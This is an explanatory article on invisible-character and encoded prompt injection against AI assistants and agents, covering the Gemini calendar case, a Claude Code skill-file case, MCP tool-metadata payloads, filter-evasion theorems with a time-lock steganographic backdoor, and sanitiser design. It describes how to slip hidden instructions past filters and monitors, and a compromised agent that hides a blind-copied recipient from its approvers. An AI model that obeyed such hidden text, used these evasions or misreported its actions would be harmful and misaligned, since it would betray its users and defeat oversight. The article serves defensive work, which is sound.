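A chatbot that passes such a test may still receive the characters and decline to act on them, rather than delete them. The outcome depends on the product and how the text reaches the model as much as on the model itself. Claude did well in FireTail's test, but a few months later Claude Code followed a hidden line in a skill file, and Rehberger got the same result from GitHub Copilot when it was running a Claude model.

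Most of these measures also cover only tag characters. In Graves's test, the hidden instructions that GPT-5.2 followed were mostly written in zero-width characters, so deleting tag characters would have made almost no difference.

### Google and the invisible calendar entry

FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines. The main example, described in vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, was a calendar invitation whose title appeared in the victim's calendar as "Meeting" but which Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also make Gemini give a false organiser, description or link. The victim did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it arrived.

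Google declined to treat this as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply, as reported by FireTail, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", or deceiving a person. Google added that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

This argument has some merit. Anyone can lie about an invitation's organiser in ordinary letters, which deleting tag characters would not prevent, and the lie works only if the recipient believes it and acts on it.

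But people can inspect a visible lie. When the lie is hidden in a calendar entry, the recipient sees an ordinary entry, hears something different from an assistant they have reason to trust, and cannot tell where the extra words came from. Google's argument also assumes that hidden text can only do harm through a person. AWS gives the example of an assistant that can manage an inbox. The user asks only for a summary, but an email contains a hidden instruction to delete everything, which the assistant can follow without anyone deceiving the user. The example is hypothetical, but in the skill-file demonstration an agent ran a command in much the same way.

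AWS calls filtering a "fundamental" component of critical applications, and Microsoft recommends it for any assistant that takes in email. AWS expects its customers to add the filter, and Microsoft advises security teams to test their own systems, so neither relies on the model's maker alone. An application developer can preserve the Welsh flag emoji, which contains tag characters, where users need it, but may forget to filter one of the sources of text. The company that runs the model is better placed to catch tag characters from every source, because all the text passes through its tokeniser.

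## Encoded text and the limits of any filter

Encoded text, such as "SGk=" for "Hi", contains no suspicious characters for a filter to find. The filter has to decode the message to check it, and people can always invent new encodings.

### Some common codes

Base64 carries files through systems built for plain text, such as email. It takes three bytes at a time, cuts their 24 binary digits into four groups of six, and uses each group to pick one of 64 characters. The first three bytes of "We open at nine" (W, e and the space) are 57 65 20 in hexadecimal and become V2Ug. If fewer than three bytes remain at the end, equals signs fill the gap, as in "SGk=".

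A letter substitution replaces each letter with another, such as the one three places later in the alphabet. Here is the sentence in both codes:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | We open at nine |
| Base64 | V2Ugb3BlbiBhdCBuaW5l |
| Letters shifted by three | Zh rshq dw qlqh |

Two other codes come from the web. Web addresses cannot contain spaces and certain other characters, so URL encoding writes a byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. "Hi" can be written `%48%69`. HTML entities give a character's code point between an ampersand and a semicolon, so "Hi" can be `&#72;&#105;`. A browser decodes entities before it draws the page, so a visitor sees "Hi" while a program that reads the raw file gets the entities.

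A filter can't block these codes without also blocking legitimate input. Many web pages embed small images as Base64, links often contain percent signs, and programmers paste both into chatbots.

### Decoding until nothing changes

A filter can decode a message before checking it, but it may need several passes because a sender can encode the text more than once. For example, "SGk%3D" is "Hi" encoded in Base64 and then in URL encoding, which writes the equals sign as %3D. The first pass gives "SGk=", the second gives "Hi", and the third changes nothing, so the filter stops. Text that decoding leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. With Base64, URL encoding and HTML entities, the filter always reaches one because each successful decoding makes the text shorter.

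Deciding what to decode is harder. The word "nine" is valid Base64 for the bytes 9E 29 DE, which are not valid UTF-8. A decoder that accepted every match would garble much ordinary English, so it needs a further test, such as whether the result is readable text.

The model should normally still receive the original message. If a student asks "What does SGk= mean?" and the filter forwards its decoded copy, the model receives "What does Hi mean?"

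The loop does not work for letter substitutions. If it shifts every letter back by three on each pass, the text never settles and returns to its starting point after 26 passes. A filter could instead try all 25 shifts and keep any that produces English, but there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the alphabet. Code-breaking methods can solve a long message without trying them all, but a short one gives them little text to analyse.

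A list of decoders also covers only the rules its author thought of. A user can tell a model that "heron" means "open" and "Tuesday" means "nine", and then write "We heron at Tuesday". No standard decoder undoes this, because the rule exists only in that conversation. The filter would have to find, understand and apply the rule, as the model does. Models can also work out some rules without being told them, as they did with English shifted into other parts of Unicode.

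### A scanner for shopping agents

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests a scanner that protects AI agents shopping through AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments. Merchants control the product descriptions that the agent reads, so a description could contain instructions to the agent. The scanner looks for suspicious phrases, compares the text with harmless examples, and checks for signs such as the name of a payment tool. The paper tests it against instructions disguised in a range of ways.

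| Disguise | Caught? |
|---|---|
| Homoglyphs from Cyrillic and Greek | Yes |
| Zero-width characters | Yes |
| Full-width letters | Yes |
| HTML entities | Yes |
| HTML comments | Yes |
| Identifiers split between several fields | Partly |
| Base64 | No |
| URL encoding | No |

Louck and colleagues give a verdict for each kind of disguise but no detection rate, so the table shows which kinds the scanner covers but not how reliably it catches them. To fix the two misses, they propose decoding Base64 and URL encoding before scanning. They did not test layered encodings, such as text URL-encoded twice, but for those they recommend the loop described above, with a fresh scan after every pass.

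The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary shopping carts. It wrongly blocked six (12%) of 50 harmless texts chosen to be difficult. With so few samples, the true rate for such texts could be from about 6% to 24%. The errors were mostly in Hebrew policy pages, programming documentation and tutorials with numbered steps, all of which naturally contain commands.

The scanner's largest weakness was malicious text reworded in plain language, which better decoding would not have fixed. Louck and colleagues had two language models reword malicious descriptions repeatedly, giving them the scanner's verdict after each attempt. The reworded text got past the scanner in 79% of cases where the instruction was to alter the purchase, and in 17% where it was to fetch another customer's payment details.

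### Counting characters per token

A filter may be able to detect that a message is encoded without decoding it. *Broken-Token* uses a characters-per-token test for this. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 GPT-4o tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. With each letter shifted three places in the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: Base64, binary digits, a cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They then chose, for each of four tokenisers, the threshold that best separated plain prompts from encoded ones.

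| Tokeniser | Flags text below | Accuracy, all prompts | Plain prompts wrongly flagged (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 characters per token | 99.9% | About 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | About 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | About 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | About 1.2% |

The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, so the one in the last column is inferred from its other figures. Each tokeniser's accuracy was identical across four of the five codes, probably because the filter caught nearly every message in those codes and its errors were on the plain prompts that all four tests shared. Plain prompts made up half of each test, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means that about 0.8% of them were flagged. At that rate, a service that receives a million plain English prompts a day would wrongly flag about 8,000.

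These rates are probably optimistic for real traffic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, and every plain prompt was in English. The filter misclassifies Chinese and Arabic as code, for the same reason that it would flag Tamil. The paper proposes adding a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which was trained mostly on English and splits Chinese characters into fragments. The three characters of 你好吗 ("How are you?") take six GPT-2 tokens. Each fragment produces at least one character when decoded separately, so the total is higher than the number of characters in the original text. For English, encoded or not, the two numbers are equal. Comparing them distinguishes Chinese from Base64, but the paper does not test messages encoded in Chinese or Arabic.

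A short coded phrase inside a long ordinary message barely changes the average, so *Broken-Token* also proposes sliding a window along the text to check a few tokens at a time. The method worked on texts as short as about three tokens, but the accuracy figures above are for whole prompts. A small window could easily flag an order number or a web address.

Counting characters per token detects codes that break words up, whatever rule they follow, but not codes that swap one word for another. "We heron at Tuesday" would pass any version of this test because it consists of common words.

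### Rules the censor does not know

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM CENSORSHIP*, turned the problem of unknown rules into a theorem. It concerns a censor that reads a model's output and decides from the meaning whether the user may have it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting rule g that the user describes.
- If the censor forbids a text x, it must also forbid the rewritten text g(x) for any user who can reverse g, because that user ends up with the same information.
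- The censor does not know which rules the user knows.

Under these assumptions, the censor has to permit every text or none. Suppose it permits "We open at nine" and forbids "The merger is on Friday". Some reversible rule swaps those two sentences and leaves every other text unchanged. A user who knows that rule can decode "We open at nine" as "The merger is on Friday", so the censor must forbid both, which contradicts the assumption that it permits the first. The same argument works for any permitted text and any forbidden one.

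The argument is valid, but it uses a very strict standard: a text is forbidden if it could carry a forbidden message to somebody. A censor would then have to block even a weather forecast, because two spies might have agreed on a secret meaning for "rain". A censor that judges most outputs correctly fails this standard but may still be useful.

The swap in the proof also does not help a real attacker, who would already need to know the forbidden sentence to write the rule. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers need a general rule, such as a cipher, that works on text they have not seen. They also note that models make mistakes when applying complicated rules, though a tool for running code removes most of this difficulty.

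The theorem covers only censors that judge the output on its own. A censor that also reads the prompt can find the rule if the user stated it there. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result does not apply to such a censor. They did not consider censors that examine a model's internal activations.

For inputs, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. A prompt can work like a program. In their example, the user supplies text with shifted letters, a rule for decoding it and a rule for encoding the answer. In general, the only way to find out what such a prompt produces is to run it. Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas real prompts have a maximum length. But Glukhov and colleagues point to virus detection, where judging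 what a program will do remains difficult in practice.

They also show that a user needs little freedom to extract a forbidden answer. Suppose a censor lets a model answer only "yes" or "no". A user could still ask, in separate conversations, whether each binary digit of the forbidden answer is 1. "Hi" takes 16 binary digits, so 16 answers would reveal it. The censor can stop this by blocking the questions, or by allowing only prompts and answers from an approved list. An approved list would be safe, but it would remove most of the reason for using a language model.

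### Puzzles that take time

A filter could also reject everything that does not read like ordinary language. This would block most ciphers, but it is not enough in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that a particular kind of time-lock puzzle is secure.

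A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced the version that Ball and colleagues use in 1996. The maker picks two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n, a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n.

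For example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 6. Squaring r six times modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a second computer would not speed this up.

The maker knows p and q, so they can use Euler's theorem to replace the exponent, here 2⁶ = 64, with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), here 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16, so the maker gets the same answer with two squarings instead of six. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t might be a billion. The solver would then need a billion squarings in sequence, while the maker would need only a few thousand multiplications.

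### Hiding the puzzle in an ordinary prompt

The proof constructs both an attacker and a model for the attacker to exploit. They work together as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request form a string of binary digits, R, which looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle.
3. The attacker runs a small language model that writes innocent prompts, but uses R in place of the random numbers that normally decide its choice of words.
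4. The target model runs the same small model over the prompt to recover R, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Suppose the small model is equally likely to write "open" or "start" after "We", and "nine" or "ten" after "at". If 0 stands for the first option and 1 for the second, "We open at ten" carries the digits 01. Everyone else sees an ordinary sentence, no less likely than it would be without the hidden digits. Real options are rarely equally likely, so the method carries any unused part of the random digits forward to the next word, which lets the target recover R exactly.

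A filter with enough time could also recover R and solve the puzzle. Without that time, it can't distinguish R from random digits, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If it blocks such prompts, it also blocks innocent ones at nearly the same rate. The target model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, because decrypting random digits rarely produces a harmful request.

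The theorem also sets a minimum difference in speed. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. Ball and colleagues do not give a value for ε. If it were ½ and the model took 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million steps. A guard model that uses a tenth of the main model's computing power is therefore outside the theorem, however large the main model is.

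### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem shows that vulnerable models can exist, but not that any deployed model is one. The target model has to search every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and nothing in ordinary training encourages this. Ball and colleagues agree that such a model is contrived, but reply that attackers have turned contrived flaws into real ones before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered theoretical. The comparison is limited because the Ethereum flaw was already in working software, whereas someone would have to build this one into a model. The result therefore matters most to a company that puts a filter around a model from a supplier it does not trust.

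A filter with as much computing power as the model can solve the puzzle, so the theorem does not apply to it. Ball and colleagues see little point in a filter that powerful, since its owner could use it in place of the model. They also ask who would check the filter. Even so, a company might accept the extra computation for a few sensitive uses.

Under standard assumptions about encryption, two variants in which the model cooperates more actively defeat any filter that runs in a realistic amount of time, even one with more computing power than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message for it. Both variants require the model to contain a decryption key, which amounts to a deliberate back door.

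The basic construction also assumes that the filter only accepts or rejects prompts. A sanitiser that rewords them could destroy the hidden message, which depends on the exact choice of words. If it changed "start" to "open", the target would recover the wrong digits and decryption would probably fail. Ball and colleagues therefore prove separately that if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive certain kinds of edit, then a prompt can trigger harmful behaviour despite a filter that makes only those edits. This result also needs a shared key, and no one has a watermark that provably survives every edit that keeps the meaning.

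### Whether the 2026 results weaken the assumption

No one has proved that repeated squaring is slow for everyone who does not know p and q, but in decades no one has found a general shortcut. A large quantum computer could factor n and then use the maker's shortcut. Newer time-lock puzzles based on lattices, a different branch of mathematics, may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their theorem covers these puzzles. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that a quantum algorithm posted in August 2026 might have threatened lattice problems, but that a theorem now appears to block it.

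In October 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions, must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly.

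The theorem on filters instead assumes that repeated squaring, a different problem, takes many steps in sequence. The new algorithms are also no threat in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory.

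A proof that P = NP would be more serious, because it would imply a polynomial-time method for factoring n. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not establish that P = NP. The assumption behind the time-lock theorem is therefore still widely believed and unproved, as it was in 2025.

### Checking the purchase instead of the text

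Glukhov and colleagues, like David C, would rather limit what untrusted text can lead to than rely on a better classifier. The shopping study contains a working example. Its main defence ignores the merchant's wording and compares the agent's shopping cart with what the merchant displayed, with a scanner as only a second line of defence. The comparison rejects a cart that contains an item the shop did not show, a changed price or a different payee. It works the same way whether the instruction that caused the change was in Base64, invisible characters or plain English.

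These checks blocked all seven kinds of altered cart that Louck and colleagues tested, with no false alarms. They did not stop a merchant who falsely wrote that the cheaper of two products was discontinued. The agent then chose the more expensive one at its displayed price, so the cart was consistent, and the checks accepted all 68 such carts. The false claim was not encoded and gave no instruction, so a decoder or a search for commands would have missed it too.

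For this case, the system asks the customer to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match and the customer has set no budget. That rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests that asked for a premium product without stating a budget, but none of the 8 that stated one.

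## Building a sanitiser, and what it costs

The shopping system can check a cart because it has a record of what the merchant displayed. An assistant that summarises a document has no such record, so its developer needs to clean the text as well. The order of the cleaning steps matters as much as which steps are used, and most steps can damage ordinary writing.

### Nine steps in order

For a chat application that accepts any language, a reasonable procedure is:

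1. Reject malformed UTF-8. Programs repair broken bytes in different ways, so the guard model and the main model could otherwise work from different text.
2. Undo the markup that the source normally uses, such as HTML entities in a web page, so that later steps examine characters and not codes for them.
3. Remove or flag invisible characters, except where their neighbours give them a purpose.
4. Normalise to NFC, which gives é a single spelling for every search that follows.
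5. Flag words that mix scripts, such as "pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters. These survive step 4.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until nothing changes, because removing one character can bring two others together.
7. Pass the identical string to the guard and the model, so that the guard cannot approve one text while the model receives another.
8. Tokenise the string with control tokens disabled, so that nothing in it can become the start of a new turn.
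9. Log the original, so that staff can investigate an attack or a complaint. The log should spell out invisible characters as code points, because an assistant may one day read it too.

Some conversions help a sanitiser find hidden text but would damage the input if the model received the result. NFKC normalisation turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it also turns superscripts into ordinary digits. Repeated decoding reveals text encoded in several layers, but it would also decode the example in a user's question about Base64. The sanitiser can run these conversions on a separate copy, search it, and then discard it. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises programmers never to decode the same input twice. Using a separate copy resolves the apparent conflict with that advice, because the text the model receives is decoded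 only once.

Step 3 needs the most judgement. Deleting everything in Unicode's "format" category would be simple, but that category includes the Arabic number sign, which Li and colleagues found to be visible. Rules based on context do less harm:

| Invisible character | Where to keep it | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | In a complete flag of England, Scotland or Wales | Remove |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Singly, between letters of a script that uses it | Remove |
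| Zero-width joiner | Between emoji, or beside a letter of a script that uses it | Remove |
| Variation selectors | After a character that an official list pairs them with | Remove |
| Direction controls | In text with right-to-left letters | Flag |

### Checking too early

Many filters fail because they check the text before they convert it to a standard form. MITRE lists this error as weakness CWE-180. In its example, a program accepts a file path only if it starts with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program ends up at the top of the disk. The fix is to work out the real path before checking it.

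Full-width letters cause the same error in text. Suppose a filter blocks the word "delete" and someone types it in full-width letters. The first letter is U+FF44 instead of U+0064, so the filter finds no match. If the tokeniser applies NFKC afterwards, as XGLM's does, the model receives the plain word. SEI CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes rules for secure programming, illustrates the problem using small variants of the angle brackets that enclose HTML tags. NFKC turns these into ordinary brackets, so a program has to normalise text before looking for tags.

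The danger depends on whether a later component changes the text. Yang and colleagues made 16,415 altered versions of control-token markers, using changes of case, extra spaces, zero-width characters, full-width forms and the four normalisation forms. With no defence, 27.3% of them produced a control token. With split_special_tokens on, 5.1% did, though the figure was 18.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of these were probably identical to the original markers, since no normalisation form changes an ASCII marker. Filters that searched for the exact markers blocked every one, which suggests that the tokenisers rarely turned a disguised marker back into a real one. Nameless tokenisation produced no control tokens from any of the altered versions, and it doesn't need to search the text.

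The best-known case of checking too early affected IIS, Microsoft's web server. IIS normally refused any web address that used two dots to reach outside the folder of public files. But it accepted the same address if the sender encoded certain characters in an unusual way, which let outsiders run programs on the machine, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000).

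The trick was overlong UTF-8, which uses more bytes for a character than it needs. The full stop, U+002E, normally takes the single byte 2E. Padding its binary digits with zeros makes them fit the two-byte pattern:

- 110 and 00000 make 11000000, which is C0;
- 10 and 101110 make 10101110, which is AE.

UTF-8 forbids this overlong form, but a decoder that doesn't enforce the rule accepts C0 AE and returns a full stop. A search for the byte 2E before decoding would miss it. In IIS, the overlong characters were the slash and the backslash. A post on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, concluded that the server decoded them after checking the path.

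Yergeau notes that a virus used an exploit of this kind against web servers in 2001. Microsoft's *Overlong UTF-8 escapes bite* (2008) identifies the IIS flaw as one of the ways the Nimda worm spread, and reports that the same type of bug had just turned up in Apache Tomcat, another server. Step 1 prevents this type of bug, because in valid UTF-8 each character has only one encoding.

### When removal creates something new

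Deleting a character joins the text on either side of it. SEI CERT's *Perform any string modifications before validation* quotes a Unicode Consortium example in which a gateway blocks the word "delete" but allows "deXlete", where X stands for a code point that Unicode never uses for text. If a program behind the gateway silently drops that code point, the text becomes "delete" after the check. hsivonen.fi's *How Many REPLACEMENT CHARACTERs?* shows that a decoder can complete a broken HTML tag in the same way by ignoring a malformed byte.

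*Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* (Bray and Hoffman, August 2025), a proposed internet standard, recommends either rejecting such input or replacing the bad code point with a placeholder, usually �. The placeholder keeps "de" and "lete" apart, as in "de�lete". The recommendation covers 2,176 code points that can never represent useful text, but not tag characters or zero-width characters.

Joining the text on either side of a deleted character helps if it happens before the check. Removing the tag space from the phishing emails let the filter find the word "funding". A sanitiser can therefore safely delete invisible characters as long as every check comes afterwards and no more characters are deleted after the checks.

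Deletion can also make a second pass necessary. Suppose two non-joiners stand between Persian letters, separated by a zero-width space. The first pass removes the space, which leaves the non-joiners side by side, and the second pass removes one of them. The loop always ends, because the number of invisible characters can only fall and NFC changes nothing when applied a second time.

AWS describes a subtler case in Java. Java stores text in 16-bit units, so a code point above U+FFFF takes two, called a high surrogate and a low surrogate. Suppose a string contains the units high, high, low, low, and the middle two form a tag character. A program that removes tag characters in a single pass deletes the middle two units, leaving the outer two next to each other, and these form a new tag character.

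This account is correct, but the problem arises only if the string contains unpaired surrogates, which valid UTF-8 cannot represent. They can still get in through JSON, a common format for sending data between programs. Bray and Hoffman point out that JSON lets a sender write any code point as an escape made of ordinary characters. The file is then valid UTF-8, but the text a program extracts from it may not be. Step 1 must therefore check the text again after the program reads the JSON.

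AWS solves this by repeating the removal until nothing changes. Its corrected code also deletes unpaired surrogates as it goes, so the first pass leaves nothing that could join up, and repeating it only confirms this.

The corrected code deletes some valid characters because it cuts each code point down to 16 bits before testing whether it is a surrogate. U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, becomes D800, so the program deletes it. The same happens to 2,047 other Chinese characters and to all of SignWriting, a script for sign languages. SEI CERT warns that Java functions limited to 16-bit values cannot handle characters above U+FFFF. Comparing the whole code point with the surrogate range would fix the fault. AWS's Python version does this, but it will not run as published because one of its comments uses Java's slashes instead of Python's #.

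### One sentence through the procedure

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Our [Welsh flag] café has 9 m² of floor and a sign saying *mi-ravam*". The flag is an emoji, and *mi-ravam*, which means "I go", is in Persian letters. The file stores é as two code points and ² as the entity `&#178;`. It also contains "Hi" in tag characters straight after the flag, but a visitor sees only the ordinary sentence.

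The bytes are valid, so step 1 accepts them, and step 2 turns the entity into ². In step 3, the sanitiser finds a complete Welsh flag and keeps all seven code points. The next two tag characters aren't part of a flag, so it removes them. The non-joiner in *mi-ravam* is between two Persian letters, so it stays.

Step 4 joins the e to its accent and leaves the superscript alone. Step 5 finds Latin and Arabic letters in the sentence but no word that mixes them. A second pass changes nothing, so the guard and the model receive the sentence as the visitor sees it. The log records the original and the two characters removed, U+E0048 and U+E0069.

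Simpler filters do worse. The blunt filter in this table applies NFKC and deletes every default ignorable character. The lenient one applies NFC and deletes tag characters unless they follow a black flag.

| Part of the sentence | Blunt filter | Lenient filter | Filter with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh flag | Plain black flag | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden "Hi" | Removed | Reaches the model | Removed |
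| *mi-ravam* | Misspelt, with its two parts joined | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 9 m² | 9 m2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The lenient filter checks where a run of tag characters begins but not where it should end. A simple length limit would also miss "Hi". The flag's own six tag characters plus the two for "Hi" make a run of only eight, and Rehberger's scanner for skill files gives its serious warning above ten.

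The filter with exceptions also leaves a small gap. The Persian letters for r and v never connect to the letter after them, so an extra non-joiner there would pass step 3 without changing how the word looks. A long Persian text could carry a message this way, at one bit per such place. The models in Graves's test rarely acted on zero-width codes without a hint, so this is a much smaller risk than a readable sentence in tag characters.

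### Removing, rejecting, showing or warning

Once a sanitiser has found a suspicious character, it can respond in four ways:

| Response | Where it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the character | Chat messages, email | A mistake changes the text without anyone noticing |
| Reject the message | Usernames, names of tools | Honest users have to find a character they cannot see |
| Show a visible marker | Approval screens, logs, program code | Clutter in languages that need invisible characters |
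| Warn the user | Files the user has chosen to open | People learn to ignore frequent warnings |

For chat, removal is usually the best default, provided the exceptions are well chosen and the original text is logged. Rejection never alters anyone's words, but it lets an attacker learn which disguises fail. For example, the reworded product descriptions that got past the shopping scanner came from models that received its verdict after each attempt.

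A visible marker preserves evidence of hidden characters, but if it lists each code point, a model may be able to decode the hidden message from the list. A note such as "2 hidden characters removed" is safer to show the model, though a person investigating the message needs the full list.

The case for visible markers is strongest on approval screens. Many AI agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The user approves a tool after seeing its name and sometimes its description, and the agent then includes the description in every prompt. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tried eight ways of planting instructions in this metadata. All eight reached the text an agent would give its model, and four got past a simple keyword filter. Only the one written in tag characters was also missing from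 the approval screen.

The test used simplified versions of a keyword filter and an approval screen, and did not include a model, so it shows what text would reach a model but not what the model would do with it. Rashidi recommends that an approval screen either show exactly what the model will receive, with a placeholder for any character the font cannot draw, or refuse to display text that has not been normalised.

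The approval screen should look up the code points rather than check the font, because a program that follows Unicode's rules hides default ignorable characters whether or not the font includes them.

### Dual-view and parity checks

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, a catalogue of 41 ways language-model systems go wrong, proposes two checks that would catch errors in the sanitiser itself. The first is a dual-view check, which compares the raw input with the cleaned text and raises an alert if cleaning removed any control or format characters. The two versions of the café sentence differ in the entity, the accent and the hidden "Hi", but only the hidden "Hi" raises an alert. Schwarz would also require approval if such characters appear near program code or database commands.

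The second check is a tokeniser-parity test, which makes sure that the guard and the main model handle unusual characters alike. Their token numbers will differ, so a practical version turns the tokens back into text. For a test string s, let G(s) be the text recovered from the guard's tokens and M(s) the text recovered from the model's. The pair passes if

G(s) = M(s) = s.

The test compares the characters the guard receives with those the model receives. It fails if the guard's tokeniser drops zero-width characters and the model's keeps them. It also fails on "9 m²" if only one tokeniser applies NFKC, which changes the text to "9 m2". The test set should include zero-width characters, direction controls and look-alike characters, and developers should run it again whenever they change either model. Passing shows that both models receive the same characters, but the guard may still misjudge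 them.

Schwarz did not test either check. A related experiment shows how little removal achieves when the visible text is itself the problem. Schwarz gave three models a database command that deletes a table, with zero-width characters between its words, and scored whether they reproduced it. No program ran the output. Each model had 100 trials:

| Model | Reproduced the command with its invisible characters | Reproduced the command without them |
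|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |

The invisible characters usually disappeared, but the command was just as destructive without them.

Text can also change after the first check. In one of Schwarz's hypothetical cases, a compromised phone app turns a photo into text and adds a hidden line. The agent treats the line as an internal instruction because it comes from a trusted component. Schwarz therefore recommends that every component check what it receives, including the output of OCR and decoders. Code that a model writes should also be checked. Firestone and colleagues cite the Unicode Standard's warning that silently ignoring malformed text is especially dangerous when the text contains code.

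### Limits that do not depend on the filter

For IIS owners who could not install Microsoft's fix, the CERT Coordination Center also suggested setting file permissions so that the server's account could not access anything outside the public folder. A disguised address might still pass the check, but the operating system would not let the server open the file.

Recent advice on AI agents follows the same principle. Schwarz recommends labelling each piece of text with its origin and keeping the label as the text moves through the system. Ordinary software should check that origin before the agent chooses a plan, uses a tool or saves anything to memory. No component should gain privileges merely because an earlier one marked its output as "system" text.

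For MCP, Rashidi recommends that the agent's software store a hash of the tool description the user approved and ask for approval again if the description changes. In the test, a server replaced a harmless description with a malicious one after approval, and the protocol did not require new approval. The software should also identify each tool by both supplier and name, so that an unknown supplier's "read_file" cannot replace the built-in one.

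Asking a person to approve each risky action fails if the agent writes the request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to email a report to the user's boss. A compromised agent blind-copies an attacker and leaves this out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the agent's description. When separate software built the request from the actual email, with both recipients listed, all fifteen refused.

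Their system, ASU, runs on a computer the agent cannot reach. It turns each proposed action into a fixed record, displays that record on the user's phone and carries out only what the record contains. Different actions must produce different displays, which rules out the look-alike text and invisible differences that ordinary screens allow. In a larger set of cases, the fifteen models caught 30% of attacks without displays of this kind and 98% with them. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

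Kodathala and colleagues used a simulated approver rather than human ones. An agent that flooded it with requests still got its way 45% to 60% of the time. They were able to measure whether seven existing agent systems limited such floods within a run, and none did.

Approval also doesn't cover actions the agent can take without asking, so its permissions have to be narrow. They should depend on the task, not on whether the text looks clean. An assistant that only summarises email needs permission to read the inbox, but not to delete or send messages. If a hidden instruction gets past every step of the sanitiser, the worst it can do is corrupt the summary.
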